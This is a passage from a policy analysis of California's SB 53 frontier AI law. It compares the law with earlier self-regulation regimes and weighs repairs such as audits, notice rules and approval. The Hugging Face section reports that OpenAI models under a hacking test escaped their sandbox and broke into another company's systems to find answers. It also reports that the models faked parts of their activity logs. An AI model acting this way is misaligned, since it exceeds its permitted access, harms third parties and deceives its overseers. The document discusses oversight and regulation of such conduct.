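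### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

Making a promise is riskier for a developer if breaking it can lead to a fine rather than only bad publicity. A law that enforces developers' promises could therefore lead them to promise less.

The separate compliance documents are the best evidence that this happens. Anthropic published its document just before the penalties began, and OpenAI followed after a watchdog accused it of breaking the law. OpenAI's document omits the promise to halt and the disputed clause, the passages a cautious lawyer would have advised leaving out.

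But OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to write a new document, because it needed one that fitted both California's law and the European code, and the Preparedness Framework defined catastrophe differently. The change reduced what the state could enforce, but OpenAI left its broader promises public, so it did not clearly promise less overall.

Several of the other changes don't fit the theory that fear of penalties was the main cause. OpenAI added its competitor clause before SB 53 had a framework duty. The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found was already common before California could fine anyone, though companies writing in late 2025 knew that the law was coming. Anthropic weakened its voluntary policy two months after moving its legal commitments elsewhere. Under the theory, the voluntary policy should have been the safest place to keep a promise to pause.

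Competition explains that change better, and Anthropic gave it as a reason. It may also explain OpenAI's request for a stricter SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. A company that mainly feared enforcement would be unlikely to ask for more of it. Unlike a promise in OpenAI's own framework, a legal duty would also bind its rivals. The article quotes a Google DeepMind employee who doubted that xAI "would ever slow down voluntarily".

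Companies may also revise a promise simply because it is about to constrain them. OpenAI had no Critical models when it first wrote rules for them, so the rules barely restricted its work. By August 2026, the same rules could have stopped work on its next major release. Enforcement, competition and approaching thresholds all became more pressing between 2025 and 2026, and only a few companies are involved, so the dates alone can't show how much each contributed to the revisions.

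Researchers could learn more by applying SaferAI's criteria to both of a company's current documents, the legal one and the voluntary one. If the legal document scored lower, mainly on firm, checkable promises, while the voluntary one kept its 2025 score, fear of penalties would be the more likely explanation. A similar fall in both scores would point more towards competition. Researchers could also compare companies above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold with those below it, which compete in the same market but don't face the same fines.

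## What earlier laws that enforce company promises have shown

For decades, regulators have held companies to rules the companies wrote themselves. Some food, chemical and pollution laws required companies to write a safety plan, and most also required them to follow it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against companies that broke their published privacy promises. SB 53 borrows from both approaches. Both had some success, but in the best-documented cases someone outside the company could inspect the plan or the premises, and SB 53 doesn't provide for that.

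### Enforced self-regulation

Ian Ayres, a law professor, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, described a model they called "enforced self-regulation" in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In this model, each company writes rules to fit its own operations and submits them to a government agency, which approves them or sends them back as too weak. A compliance group inside the company then enforces the rules. If managers overrule the group, its head must report this to the agency. Government inspectors check that the group is doing its job, and a company that breaks an approved rule breaks the law.

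SB 53 leaves out the approval step, which was Ayres and Braithwaite's main protection against companies drafting rules to get around the purpose of the law. They expected the model to work best for large companies that could afford a serious compliance group, and to work only if the government could impose stricter rules on a company that abused its freedom. Large AI developers can afford such a group, but California's Attorney General can only seek a fine from a developer whose framework is too weak, not write a stricter rule for it.

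### When planning laws should work

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) places this model in a wider family of laws that make companies plan. A regulator can tell companies which equipment to use, but this works poorly when companies differ a lot or their technology keeps changing. It can instead set a result they must achieve, such as a limit on emissions, but this works poorly when results are expensive to measure. If both problems are present, the regulator may do better to make each company study its own risks and plan for them.

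Frontier AI seems to fit. Only a few companies build these models, and in fairly similar ways, but the technology changes quickly. Nobody can measure how much a safeguard has reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

Coglianese and Lazer also modelled what the government has to enforce. Planning costs a company *C*, and carrying out the plan then brings it a net gain *M*, which can be negative. The company learns *M* only after planning, and before that has only an estimate, *E(M)*.

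| Is planning worth its cost to the company? | Is carrying out the plan profitable? | What the government must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, *E(M)* > *C* | Yes, *M* > 0 | Nothing |
| No, *E(M)* < *C* | Yes, *M* > 0 | Planning |
| Yes, *E(M)* > *C* | No, *M* < 0 | Carrying out the plan |
| No, *E(M)* < *C* | No, *M* < 0 | Both |

They thought the last row was probably the most common. It also seems to fit many AI safeguards, since a developer that delays a release to protect strangers bears the cost itself.

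The model also shows how enforcement can backfire. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a way to save $1 million, so planning is worth $100,000 to it on average. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the company to adopt it at a cost of $2 million. The expected value of planning then falls to minus $100,000, so the company is better off not planning.

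A developer that has promised expensive safeguards for any model with a dangerous ability has a similar reason not to test for that ability too thoroughly. It could also promise less in the first place. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that a government that enforces companies' plans must also be able to judge the planning, because otherwise companies will write the plans that cost them least. SB 53 has the combination they warned about, a firm duty to follow the plan and a weak duty to write a good one.

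### Who reviewed the plans

The table compares SB 53 with the programmes Coglianese and Lazer describe.

| Programme | Who reviewed the plan | Did the company have to follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| US meat and poultry | Agriculture Department staff, after the plan was in use | Yes |
| US seafood | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors, at yearly visits | Yes |
| Canadian seafood | The government, before the plan took effect | Yes |
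| US chemical accidents | Federal and state inspectors, who could arrive unannounced | Yes |
| Massachusetts toxic chemicals | A planner authorised by the state | No |
| SB 53 | Nobody, unless the Attorney General investigates | Yes |

The Massachusetts plans were confidential, so neighbours couldn't use them to put pressure on a factory. SB 53 improves on this because anyone can read the unredacted parts of a framework. But a member of the public who finds a framework too weak can only complain about it, whereas the Massachusetts planner could refuse to certify a plan.

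### What happened in meat and seafood plants

In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry companies to identify the points in their process where they could control contamination. Each company set a limit for each point, such as a temperature, and decided how to monitor it and what to do if something went wrong. It also had to keep records that inspectors could read.

After the rules took effect, the department's tests found *Salmonella* 10% to 60% less often, depending on the type of meat. Illness from seven bacteria that the government tracks fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that these before-and-after figures have no comparison group. The department had also set its own limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* alongside the plans, so the plans may not have caused all of the improvement.

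The plans were often poor. The department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44. At 42 of those, the company had not completed its analysis of the hazards. The department had inspectors at every plant, but they had spent their careers inspecting carcasses by sight and smell. They could tell whether a plant was following its plan, but most lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was good. Officials at the two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review every plan.

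Seafood inspection was less thorough. FDA inspectors visited once a year and usually checked one product line. In about half of their visits that line wasn't running, so they could only read the paperwork. Three years into the programme, most seafood processors still had plans that broke the rules.

A meat plant's incomplete hazard analysis is comparable to an AI developer's framework that leaves out a danger. Axduty to comply is least likely to expose this kind of failure, because a company can fully comply with an incomplete plan. Since 42 of 47 plants had this problem even with an inspector on site, developers whose frameworks no official has to read are unlikely to do much better. Still, contamination fell while many of the plans were defective, so a planning law may do some good even when compliance is poor.

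### Two tests of pollution planning

The best evidence comes from laws on toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 states began requiring factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. Researchers could compare these states with the ones that had no such requirement.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) tracked just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes at plants legally required to plan with changes at other plants. The plants required to plan cut their total toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash) describes an earlier presentation of Bennear's research, in which the difference was nearly 60,000 pounds of toxic chemicals.

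A second study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, linked state pollution-prevention programmes to average releases that were 11.5% to 12.4% lower. It also raises a problem with the data, which come from the factories' own reports. Closer monitoring can raise or lower reported pollution, depending on whether the regulator can check the figures. A factory that expects no check could report less pollution than it releases. AI developers also run and report many of their own safety tests, so the same doubt would apply to any study based on their transparency reports.

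How long the reductions lasted is unconfirmed. There is some reason to expect them to shrink, because a factory will tend to find the cheapest savings when it writes its first plan and have less left to find in later ones.

These results support requiring companies to plan, but they are much weaker evidence for punishing a company that departs from its plan. Massachusetts never required factories to carry out their plans, yet about 80% of those in one survey carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. Factories that used less of a toxic chemical also bought less of it, so their interests overlapped with the public's. An AI developer has a similar interest in protecting its model weights from theft, but it has much less to gain from holding back a popular model for another month of testing.

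Other results were more mixed. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 factories, some of which had adopted environmental management systems because their customers insisted. Managers at those factories reported better energy use and recycling and fewer spills than managers at factories without such systems, but no clear difference on other measures. In a voluntary federal programme for metal finishers, many of the improvements had happened before the programme began. Coglianese and Nash thought such methods deserved more use but weren't reliable enough to be the main way of protecting the environment. They reported a concern that companies without strong incentives would "simply go through the motions". Bennear and Coglianese (2012), in *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, similarly thought flexible rules in general could sometimes work, to some degree.

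### How the FTC enforced privacy promises

The FTC's privacy cases began from a different legal idea, the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Federal law has never required most companies to publish a privacy policy, but if a shop's website promises not to sell customers' addresses and the shop sells them, the FTC can treat the broken promise as deception. It must show that the promise was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that mattered, but not that the company meant to lie.

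*The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) argues that the FTC's privacy cases became something like a body of judge-made law. Nearly all of the cases settled, so judges rarely ruled on the FTC's theories. But other companies studied the settlements to learn what the agency expected, which made the FTC more influential on privacy than almost any statute.

Besides requiring a company to keep its promises, the settlements could make it set up a full privacy programme, hire independent professionals to assess the programme and notify the FTC of changes that affected its compliance. The FTC therefore got these assessments only after it had caught a company in a deception. It usually couldn't fine a company for a first deception, but it could seek penalties from one that broke a settlement order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion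 over claims that it had violated the order.

In California, by contrast, the Attorney General can seek a fine for the first broken promise, though a far smaller one. SB 53 doesn't provide for years of outside assessment after a breach, but a developer might agree to that in a settlement. With so few developers, the state could go years without a settlement for the others to study.

Solove and Hartzog argue that the FTC did more than enforce companies' promises. Over time, it also acted against practices it considered unfair or inadequate, including poor data security, as in *Wyndham* and *LabMD*. A company with a vague policy was therefore still at some risk. SB 53's compliance duty offers no comparable fallback, since a developer that promised little can satisfy it by doing little. The Attorney General would have to rely on other laws, as he did in his November lawsuit against OpenAI.

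California's Online Privacy Protection Act, in force since 2004, goes further than the FTC's approach. It requires operators of commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it. SB 53 combines the same two duties. But a website operator is liable for breaking its policy only if it did so knowingly and wilfully, or negligently and materially, while SB 53's compliance duty has no such limits.

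### Gateway Learning and the changed policy

In 2004 the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, a company that had weakened a promise after people relied on it. Gateway, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* products for teaching children to read, promised on its website not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting that information, including the age range and sex of customers' children, to marketers. Two months later it rewrote its privacy policy to allow such sharing, and continued to rent out information it had collected under the old one.

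The FTC alleged that Gateway had acted deceptively by renting out customers' information while the old promise was still on its website. It also alleged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair, even though the new policy openly allowed the sharing, and that Gateway had failed to tell customers about the change as it had promised to. Gateway settled without admitting that it had broken the law. It gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreed not to share the older information unless customers actively consented.

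SB 53 has no counterpart to the FTC's unfairness claim against Gateway. Gateway could set whatever terms it liked for new customers, but the FTC held it to its old terms for existing ones. Under SB 53, a developer that weakens its framework can generally apply the new version at once, even to a model it has already released. Suppose a developer promised to monitor a model for biological misuse for two years, and hospitals and laboratories bought access. If the developer then cut the monitoring period to three months, it would probably still comply with SB 53 as long as it published the change and a justification on time.

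A customer that bought access because of the longer promise would have a complaint much like that of Gateway's customers, and the FTC might take it up. The comparison is weaker for people who aren't customers. The parents in *Gateway* had handed over information about their children and couldn't take it back. Most of the people a biological attack would kill have given the developer nothing and never read its framework, so it is harder to argue that the developer must keep its old promise because they relied on it. *Gateway* was also a settlement, so it doesn't bind courts.

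### Whether privacy policies became weaker

A company that fears a deception case can keep its promises or make fewer of them. Gateway rewrote its policy to promise less, but only after it had broken the original.

The wider evidence is suggestive at best. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021) covers more than a million English-language policies from over 130,000 websites across two decades. The policies doubled in length and became about one school grade harder to read, and they often failed to mention common tracking technologies. But longer policies aren't necessarily vaguer or more permissive, and some of the growth must reflect new privacy laws and more complicated uses of data. No known study separates the effect of FTC enforcement from these other causes.

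The FTC's experience therefore doesn't show that enforcement made companies promise less. But published policies were still not easy to read after two decades of enforcement, which is discouraging for a law that depends on outsiders reading frameworks and noticing when they change.

### What carries over to AI developers

SB 53 covers only a few companies, while the federal rules on chemical accidents covered more than 15,000 facilities under one agency and more than 25,000 under another. Those agencies could never have read every plan closely, but a small team in California could read every framework in a few weeks, so the number of plans doesn't justify leaving them unreviewed. Expertise is the harder problem, as it was in the meat plants, because the people best able to judge a framework mostly work for the developers.

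The small number of developers also makes the law's effects harder to study. Bennear could compare thousands of factories in states with and without planning laws. Nearly all the large AI developers do business in California, which leaves few to compare them with, and one company's change of strategy could hide any effect of the law.

Major oil blowouts and AI catastrophes are both too rare for a regulator to judge a safety law by counting them. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of a study of safety rules for dangerous industries, suggests that regulators and companies track near misses and other warning signs instead. It adds that such data may be too loosely connected to major accidents to serve as an enforceable standard. For AI, a near miss might be a model that escapes a test environment without hurting anyone. SB 53 collects little of this information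 because its reporting threshold is high.

The biggest difference is inspection. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in 2010, the United States required offshore oil companies to run their own safety management systems. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, the regulator had about 120 inspectors in 2016, who carried out more than 20,000 inspections and visited active drilling rigs every month. It also kept hundreds of detailed technical rules, down to the colour of the signs warning of poisonous gas, so a weak company plan wasn't the only protection. Even so, it struggled to hire engineers because oil companies paid more, and California would probably have the same trouble competing with AI developers.

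*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended independent checks, drawing on case studies from energy and consumer products, but SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections and has no technical rules underlying the frameworks.

Without inspectors, the state depends on what companies record and what their employees report. One critic of the meat rules warned that companies had little reason not to falsify their records unless the law protected whistleblowers. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, which may make it better than the early food-safety rules at catching a company that lies about following its plan. Whistleblowers help less when a company has honestly followed a plan that left out the danger.

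## Ways to limit weakening and the constitutional risks they bring back

The food, chemical and offshore oil rules all provided for outside checks on companies, but SB 53 doesn't. California could add a similar check, or make frameworks harder to weaken, in several ways. Under most of them, the state would write some of the rules that developers now write for themselves. That makes the law harder to evade and can make it less vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge. But any penalty would then depend more on the state's wording, which a developer can challenge as vague.

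### The Hugging Face hack and what followed

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require a report because the hack injured nobody, caused no catastrophe and happened during a safety evaluation. KQED also reports that the state had no grounds to fine OpenAI, since the company had missed no required report and nobody had proven that it breached its own framework.

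The state's reading of its own law is open to argument. SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking, but the agents also faked parts of their activity logs, according to an outside investigation described by Mission Local. The test wasn't obviously designed to bring out that deception. The state could answer that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said only that the hack "did not meet the threshold". So a rule that the legislature wrote can produce much the same kind of dispute as OpenAI's clause on misalignment safeguards.

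On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined serious incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. The definition closely fits the Hugging Face hack but would not cover a model that sabotaged research inside its own company. OpenAI did not ask for new limits on developers' freedom to rewrite their frameworks.

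It also raised suspicions about OpenAI's motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared and thought the cost of extra staff and monitoring could become a regulatory "moat" protecting established companies. A year earlier, while arguing for fewer state rules, OpenAI had similarly warned Newsom that early-stage teams often can't absorb compliance costs. But if the new duties applied only above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, start-ups would be exempt and the burden would fall on large rivals such as xAI. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be needed even if OpenAI gained from them.

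Wiener's spokesperson did not respond when Politico asked about the request. In July, Wiener had told KQED that SB 53 was "meaningful and impactful", though he didn't consider the work finished. He was blunter in September, when he told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the hack. That month he also joined the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws in asking AI companies to agree to slow development, with independent verification, according to his office's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

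The legislative session ended on 31 August with no known amendment to SB 53. Legislators passed two bills on AI auditing, which Newsom signed on 9 September. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, as CIO Dive reported. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with a law of this kind, after Connecticut and Virginia.

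Newsom went further in September, when he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require independent verification of frameworks and how to widen incident reporting to include losses of control (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting report, published on 18 November, mainly proposes that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Companies would also have to undergo independent testing at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment, and the state could order an emergency shutdown. The proposal nearly reverses the approach of SB 53, which rested on the idea that the state did not yet know enough to write the standard.

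None of it was law in early December. At an October hearing on SB 53, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would issue an order to prepare agencies for them. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to build on the report (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*).

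The table lists six possible repairs. Its last two columns are predictions, because no court has ruled on any of these repairs for AI frameworks.

| Repair | Weakness it addresses | Vagueness | Compelled speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a change | A developer can weaken a rule and release a model the same day | Less risk than now | About the same |
| Ban on weakening without cause | A developer can drop any promise | Much more risk | Somewhat more |
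| State-set minimum | A framework can promise almost nothing | More risk, unless the minimum is precise | Less for conduct, more for required opinions |
| Independent audits | Nobody checks compliance | Somewhat more risk | Somewhat more |
| Approval by a regulator | Nobody reviews weak frameworks or revisions | More risk, unless the criteria are precise | More, if officials review opinions |
| Filing instead of publishing | Developers redact or blur sensitive details | About the same | Somewhat less |

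### Notice before a change takes effect

SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after a material change to publish it. A notice rule would instead require the developer to publish the new text first and keep following the old one for a set period, such as 30 days. Under that rule, the company in the earlier example that deleted its promise of outside testing on 2 March could not have relied on the deletion when it released its model on 5 March.

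There is no known proposal to do this in frontier AI law, but electricity regulation has long done something similar with standards that companies write themselves. Under the Federal Power Act, a utility writes its own schedule of rates and must charge what the schedule says. It normally has to give 60 days' notice before changing a rate, and the federal regulator can suspend the change for up to five months while it investigates.

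A waiting period would reduce the vagueness problem, because everyone would know which version applied on a given day. It would barely affect the compelled speech problem, because following the old rule for another month is conduct rather than speech, and a notice that a clause will lapse on 1 April is purely factual. The legislature could even drop the duty to justify the change, which is probably the part most open to challenge after *X Corp.* But the Attorney General would then have no explanation to test against a company's emails.

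The trade groups would object that a company would have to wait a month to use a better filter. A law could let developers add a safeguard immediately as long as they kept the old one running, so no one would have to argue about which was better. Running two filters may be slow or expensive, so the law would probably need an emergency exception too.

Advance notice would give employees, customers and the Attorney General some time to object before the release, but it wouldn't stop a company willing to wait from weakening its framework.

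### A ban on weakening without cause

A stricter law would forbid a developer to remove or weaken a safeguard without a good reason, such as evidence that the safeguard doesn't work. This would address ARI's complaint about discarded commitments, but no known state or federal bill contains such a ban.

It would bring back the vagueness objection in a severe form, because a court would have to decide what counts as weakening and as a cause. Suppose a developer replaces 200 hours of human testing with 20,000 automated attacks. Its expert says the new test is harder to pass, and the state's expert says it misses the attacks a skilled biologist would try. As in *LabMD*, a judge would have no rule for choosing between them.

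The legislature would also have to decide whether competition is a good enough cause. Anthropic cited less careful rivals when it dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI's competitor clause relies on the same reasoning. Accepting that reason would permit some of the retreats that most worry safety critics, but rejecting it could hold a careful company to a burdensome rule while a rival that had never promised anything released its model first.

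A legislature could avoid some of this by listing forbidden changes that are easy to recognise, such as reducing a stated number of hours, removing an outside tester or changing "will" to "may". But developers could get around the list by writing frameworks without numbers or the word "will". Coglianese and Lazer described this problem, in which enforcing a plan more strictly gives companies a reason to plan less.

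The risk of compelling speech depends on which parts of its framework the developer must keep. A state can probably require a developer to keep running a test. A requirement to keep publishing "we consider loss of control a serious danger" after the developer's leaders have changed their minds would be much harder to defend, and would resemble the compelled endorsement in the conflict minerals case.

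A narrower ban could follow *Gateway* and hold each model, until its release, to the framework in force when the developer began testing it. Any change would apply only to later models. The developer could still weaken its framework, but not to release a model that had already tested badly. The state would have to define when the testing of a new model begins, which may be difficult when a developer updates the same model every few weeks.

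### Minimum content

A minimum could apply to the document or to the company's behaviour, and the constitutional risks of the two are quite different.

New York has taken a step towards the first kind by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. California could, for example, require every framework to state a measurable threshold or name the outside testers. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. More detail would give the Attorney General more to enforce. But a developer that never had a threshold would have to make a forecast to set one, and the state would have trouble defending that requirement after *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*.

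A minimum for behaviour could require that an outside team spend at least 200 hours attacking a biological filter before release. The developer would have to arrange the test and keep records of it, but it wouldn't have to say anything about catastrophe, and it could publicly call the test pointless and still comply. The courts in *NetChoice* and *Sanchez* treated this sort of direct regulation as an alternative to compelled speech. The state could probably demand proof of the 200 hours too.

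However, the state would give up the authorship argument, because it would have written the minimum itself. Developers could ask whether a subsidiary counts as an outside team, or whether 50 AI agents working for four hours make 200 hours. The November recommendations call for independent testing through "all stages" of training, development and deployment, and a developer could reasonably ask where one stage ends and whether an abandoned training run counts. These are ordinary disputes about a regulation, and business rules with civil penalties often survive them. Akerman lists similarly unclear terms in Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk, including "expert-level assistance" and "meaningful human oversight", but still expects a vagueness challenge to be hard to win.

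A vaguer minimum, such as "appropriate independent testing", would give developers less notice of what the law requires, but it would last longer than a precise one, which could become useless. Hours are a poor measure of a test, as the work on GPT-5.3-Codex showed, and a developer could satisfy the rule by hiring a weak team. An agency that could update the numbers and answer questions would help with both problems, but SB 53 has no such agency. SB 813 could supply some of the expertise, because it requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. But under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), failing to meet one of those standards does not by itself create liability.

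A minimum for a model's answers, such as a list of biology questions it must refuse, would be harder to defend, because courts haven't settled whether those answers are protected speech.

### Independent audits

Independent auditing is the only one of these repairs already in a state framework law, that of Illinois. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law, including whether it followed its own framework. Akerman describes the main rules. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier AI safety and can't share a financial interest with the developer. The developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The report must say whether the developer has *substantially* complied and identify any material deviations, and the lead auditor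 must sign a certification. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send copies to the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency.

The right to see documents may matter most. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI confined them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. An Illinois auditor could insist on seeing records about any safeguards the framework promised.

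Another worry is that investigators may depend on the developer for funding. The METR inquiry used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and ran on a model from the same family as the ones that took part in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. A developer that can cut off an investigator's credits has some power over the investigation, although this doesn't show that METR's findings were biased, and investigators need access to expensive models from somewhere. SB 813 lets a designated organization accept payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

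*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, acknowledges that California's system is voluntary, so no developer has to hire a verification organization to develop or release a model. The main incentive is legal. If an AI system harms someone who then sues, a court can consider that the system was audited under one of the identified standards, though the audit won't settle the case. A developer that expects lawsuits might find an audit worth paying for, but one that plans to break its framework probably won't.

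Industry groups that opposed the Illinois bill complained that it lacked standards. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, said it would have private auditors make "highly subjective determinations", and Chamber of Progress called it "all liability and no standards". TechNet's complaint is fair when a framework is vague, because an auditor can count testing hours but can only give an opinion on whether safeguards were "sufficient". Chamber of Progress's complaint seems overstated, because an unfavourable audit isn't itself among the violations that Akerman lists. A developer pays a penalty for failing to hire an auditor or for breaking its framework, and the audit gives the Attorney General evidence of any breach of the framework.

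The auditor looks for substantial compliance, but the duty to follow the framework covers every breach. A developer could therefore get a clean report and still face a penalty for finishing a safety review a day late. Illinois could fix this by limiting penalties to material breaches, as the Californian trade groups wanted, but that would lead to another argument over the word "material".

The speech risk comes from making the developer publish the audit report. Much of the report will consist of facts about the developer's own operations, which are relatively easy to compel under *Sanchez*, but it will also contain the auditor's judgement of the company, with which the company may disagree. The risk is lower because readers will know that the auditor wrote the report and the developer can post a reply. The state could lower it further by publishing the report on its own website instead of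 requiring the developer to publish it. Akerman thinks a court could treat the Illinois disclosures as factual because nobody disputes the importance of having a policy on these risks. It wrote that before *Sanchez*, and a developer would now answer that it objects to having to predict the risk.

A developer can still weaken its framework before an audit. Illinois could borrow from the audit clause that California dropped in 2025 and have auditors judge whether a framework is clear enough to audit. That would at least discourage vague drafting without prescribing any particular safeguard.

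### Approval and the federal bills

California could add the approval step from Ayres and Braithwaite's model if it could hire people able to judge the frameworks. Approval would improve fair notice in one respect, because a developer and the agency could agree on the meaning of an unclear clause, such as OpenAI's clause on misalignment safeguards, before anyone broke it.

But officials need criteria for refusing approval, and "adequate" is too vague to be one. Courts are especially wary of giving officials open-ended power to grant or deny permission to speak. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a city could not give its mayor unlimited discretion over permits for newspaper racks. An agency that could reject a framework because it disliked the company's opinion of the danger would have a similar problem. That power would also undo the main free-speech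 advantage of a framework law, since the developer would no longer be choosing its own words. It would be safer to require approval only for the operating rules, such as tests and security measures, and not for the company's views.

If the government approves models instead of documents, officials don't edit a company's policy, but they gain power over whether a product can exist. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three federal proposals that would partly adopt this approach. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

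Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least strict on standards because it sets no binding federal ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, the closest any of these proposals comes to the inspectors in meat plants. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position might not need to point to a broken promise in a developer's framework. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

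To the extent that these bills regulate testing and release, they raise less of a compelled-speech problem than SB 53 does, because an evaluator inside the company can watch a test without the company having to publish a view on it. The word "dangerous" is again open to a vagueness objection, and a developer whose model the government blocks has far more to lose than one facing a $1 million fine. Developers might also argue that blocking a model's release is a prior restraint on speech, though whether that argument succeeds again depends on how courts classify a model's output.

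Anthropic has suggested leaving at least some of these decisions to judges. According to Leathley, it told Newsom in October that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. A court order takes longer than an agency's refusal, but the state would have to prove its case, and the judge would have to give reasons that other developers could read. Rozen (2026) reports in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* that Anthropic had also asked Congress in June to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models.

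A federal law could replace part of the Illinois system without overriding it. Akerman explains that the state's emergency agency may accept federal rules as equivalent, but only if they require independent audits and equivalent incident reports, and treat catastrophic risk similarly.

### The European code

The European Union already combines company-written frameworks with a regulator that can assess them. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the underlying duties in the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and reviews the document at least once a year. It must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted framework, and any update, within five business days of confirming it, and keep a log of how and why the framework changed.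 It is also expected to use outside evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it can't find anyone qualified.

The regulator can demand information, evaluate a model itself and tell a company to add safeguards or withdraw the model, though it doesn't approve the framework in advance. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

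CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, finds that the EU regime covers more models than any US state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. An American legislature would have trouble copying the EU's wider coverage of harms, because a duty to assess manipulation would make companies give opinions about persuasive speech. Such a duty would be much closer to the reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *NetChoice* than anything in SB 53 is.

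The enforcement method would transfer better. If a California agency first had to tell a developer which safeguard was missing, and could fine it only for ignoring that instruction, the developer could hardly claim that it lacked notice. This would resemble the FTC's settlement orders, though *LabMD* shows that the instruction would have to be specific. The drawback is that a developer's first failure would go unpunished, and with AI that failure might be the one that causes serious harm.

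### Filing with the state instead of publishing

The European code also makes the regulator the main reader. A signatory publishes a summary of its framework only if, and to the extent that, the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks. California could do the same and have developers file the full text confidentially. SB 53 already exempts incident reports, internal-use risk assessments and certain employee reports from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature's digest.

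A company might write a more exact framework if attackers and competitors couldn't read it. It could state the precise test score that triggers a safeguard, or explain how its monitoring works. The state would also see passages that the company now redacts.

Filing confidentially with the government would bring little constitutional benefit, since the reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *NetChoice* were also confidential. It wouldn't help with vagueness, because filing an unclear clause doesn't make it clearer.

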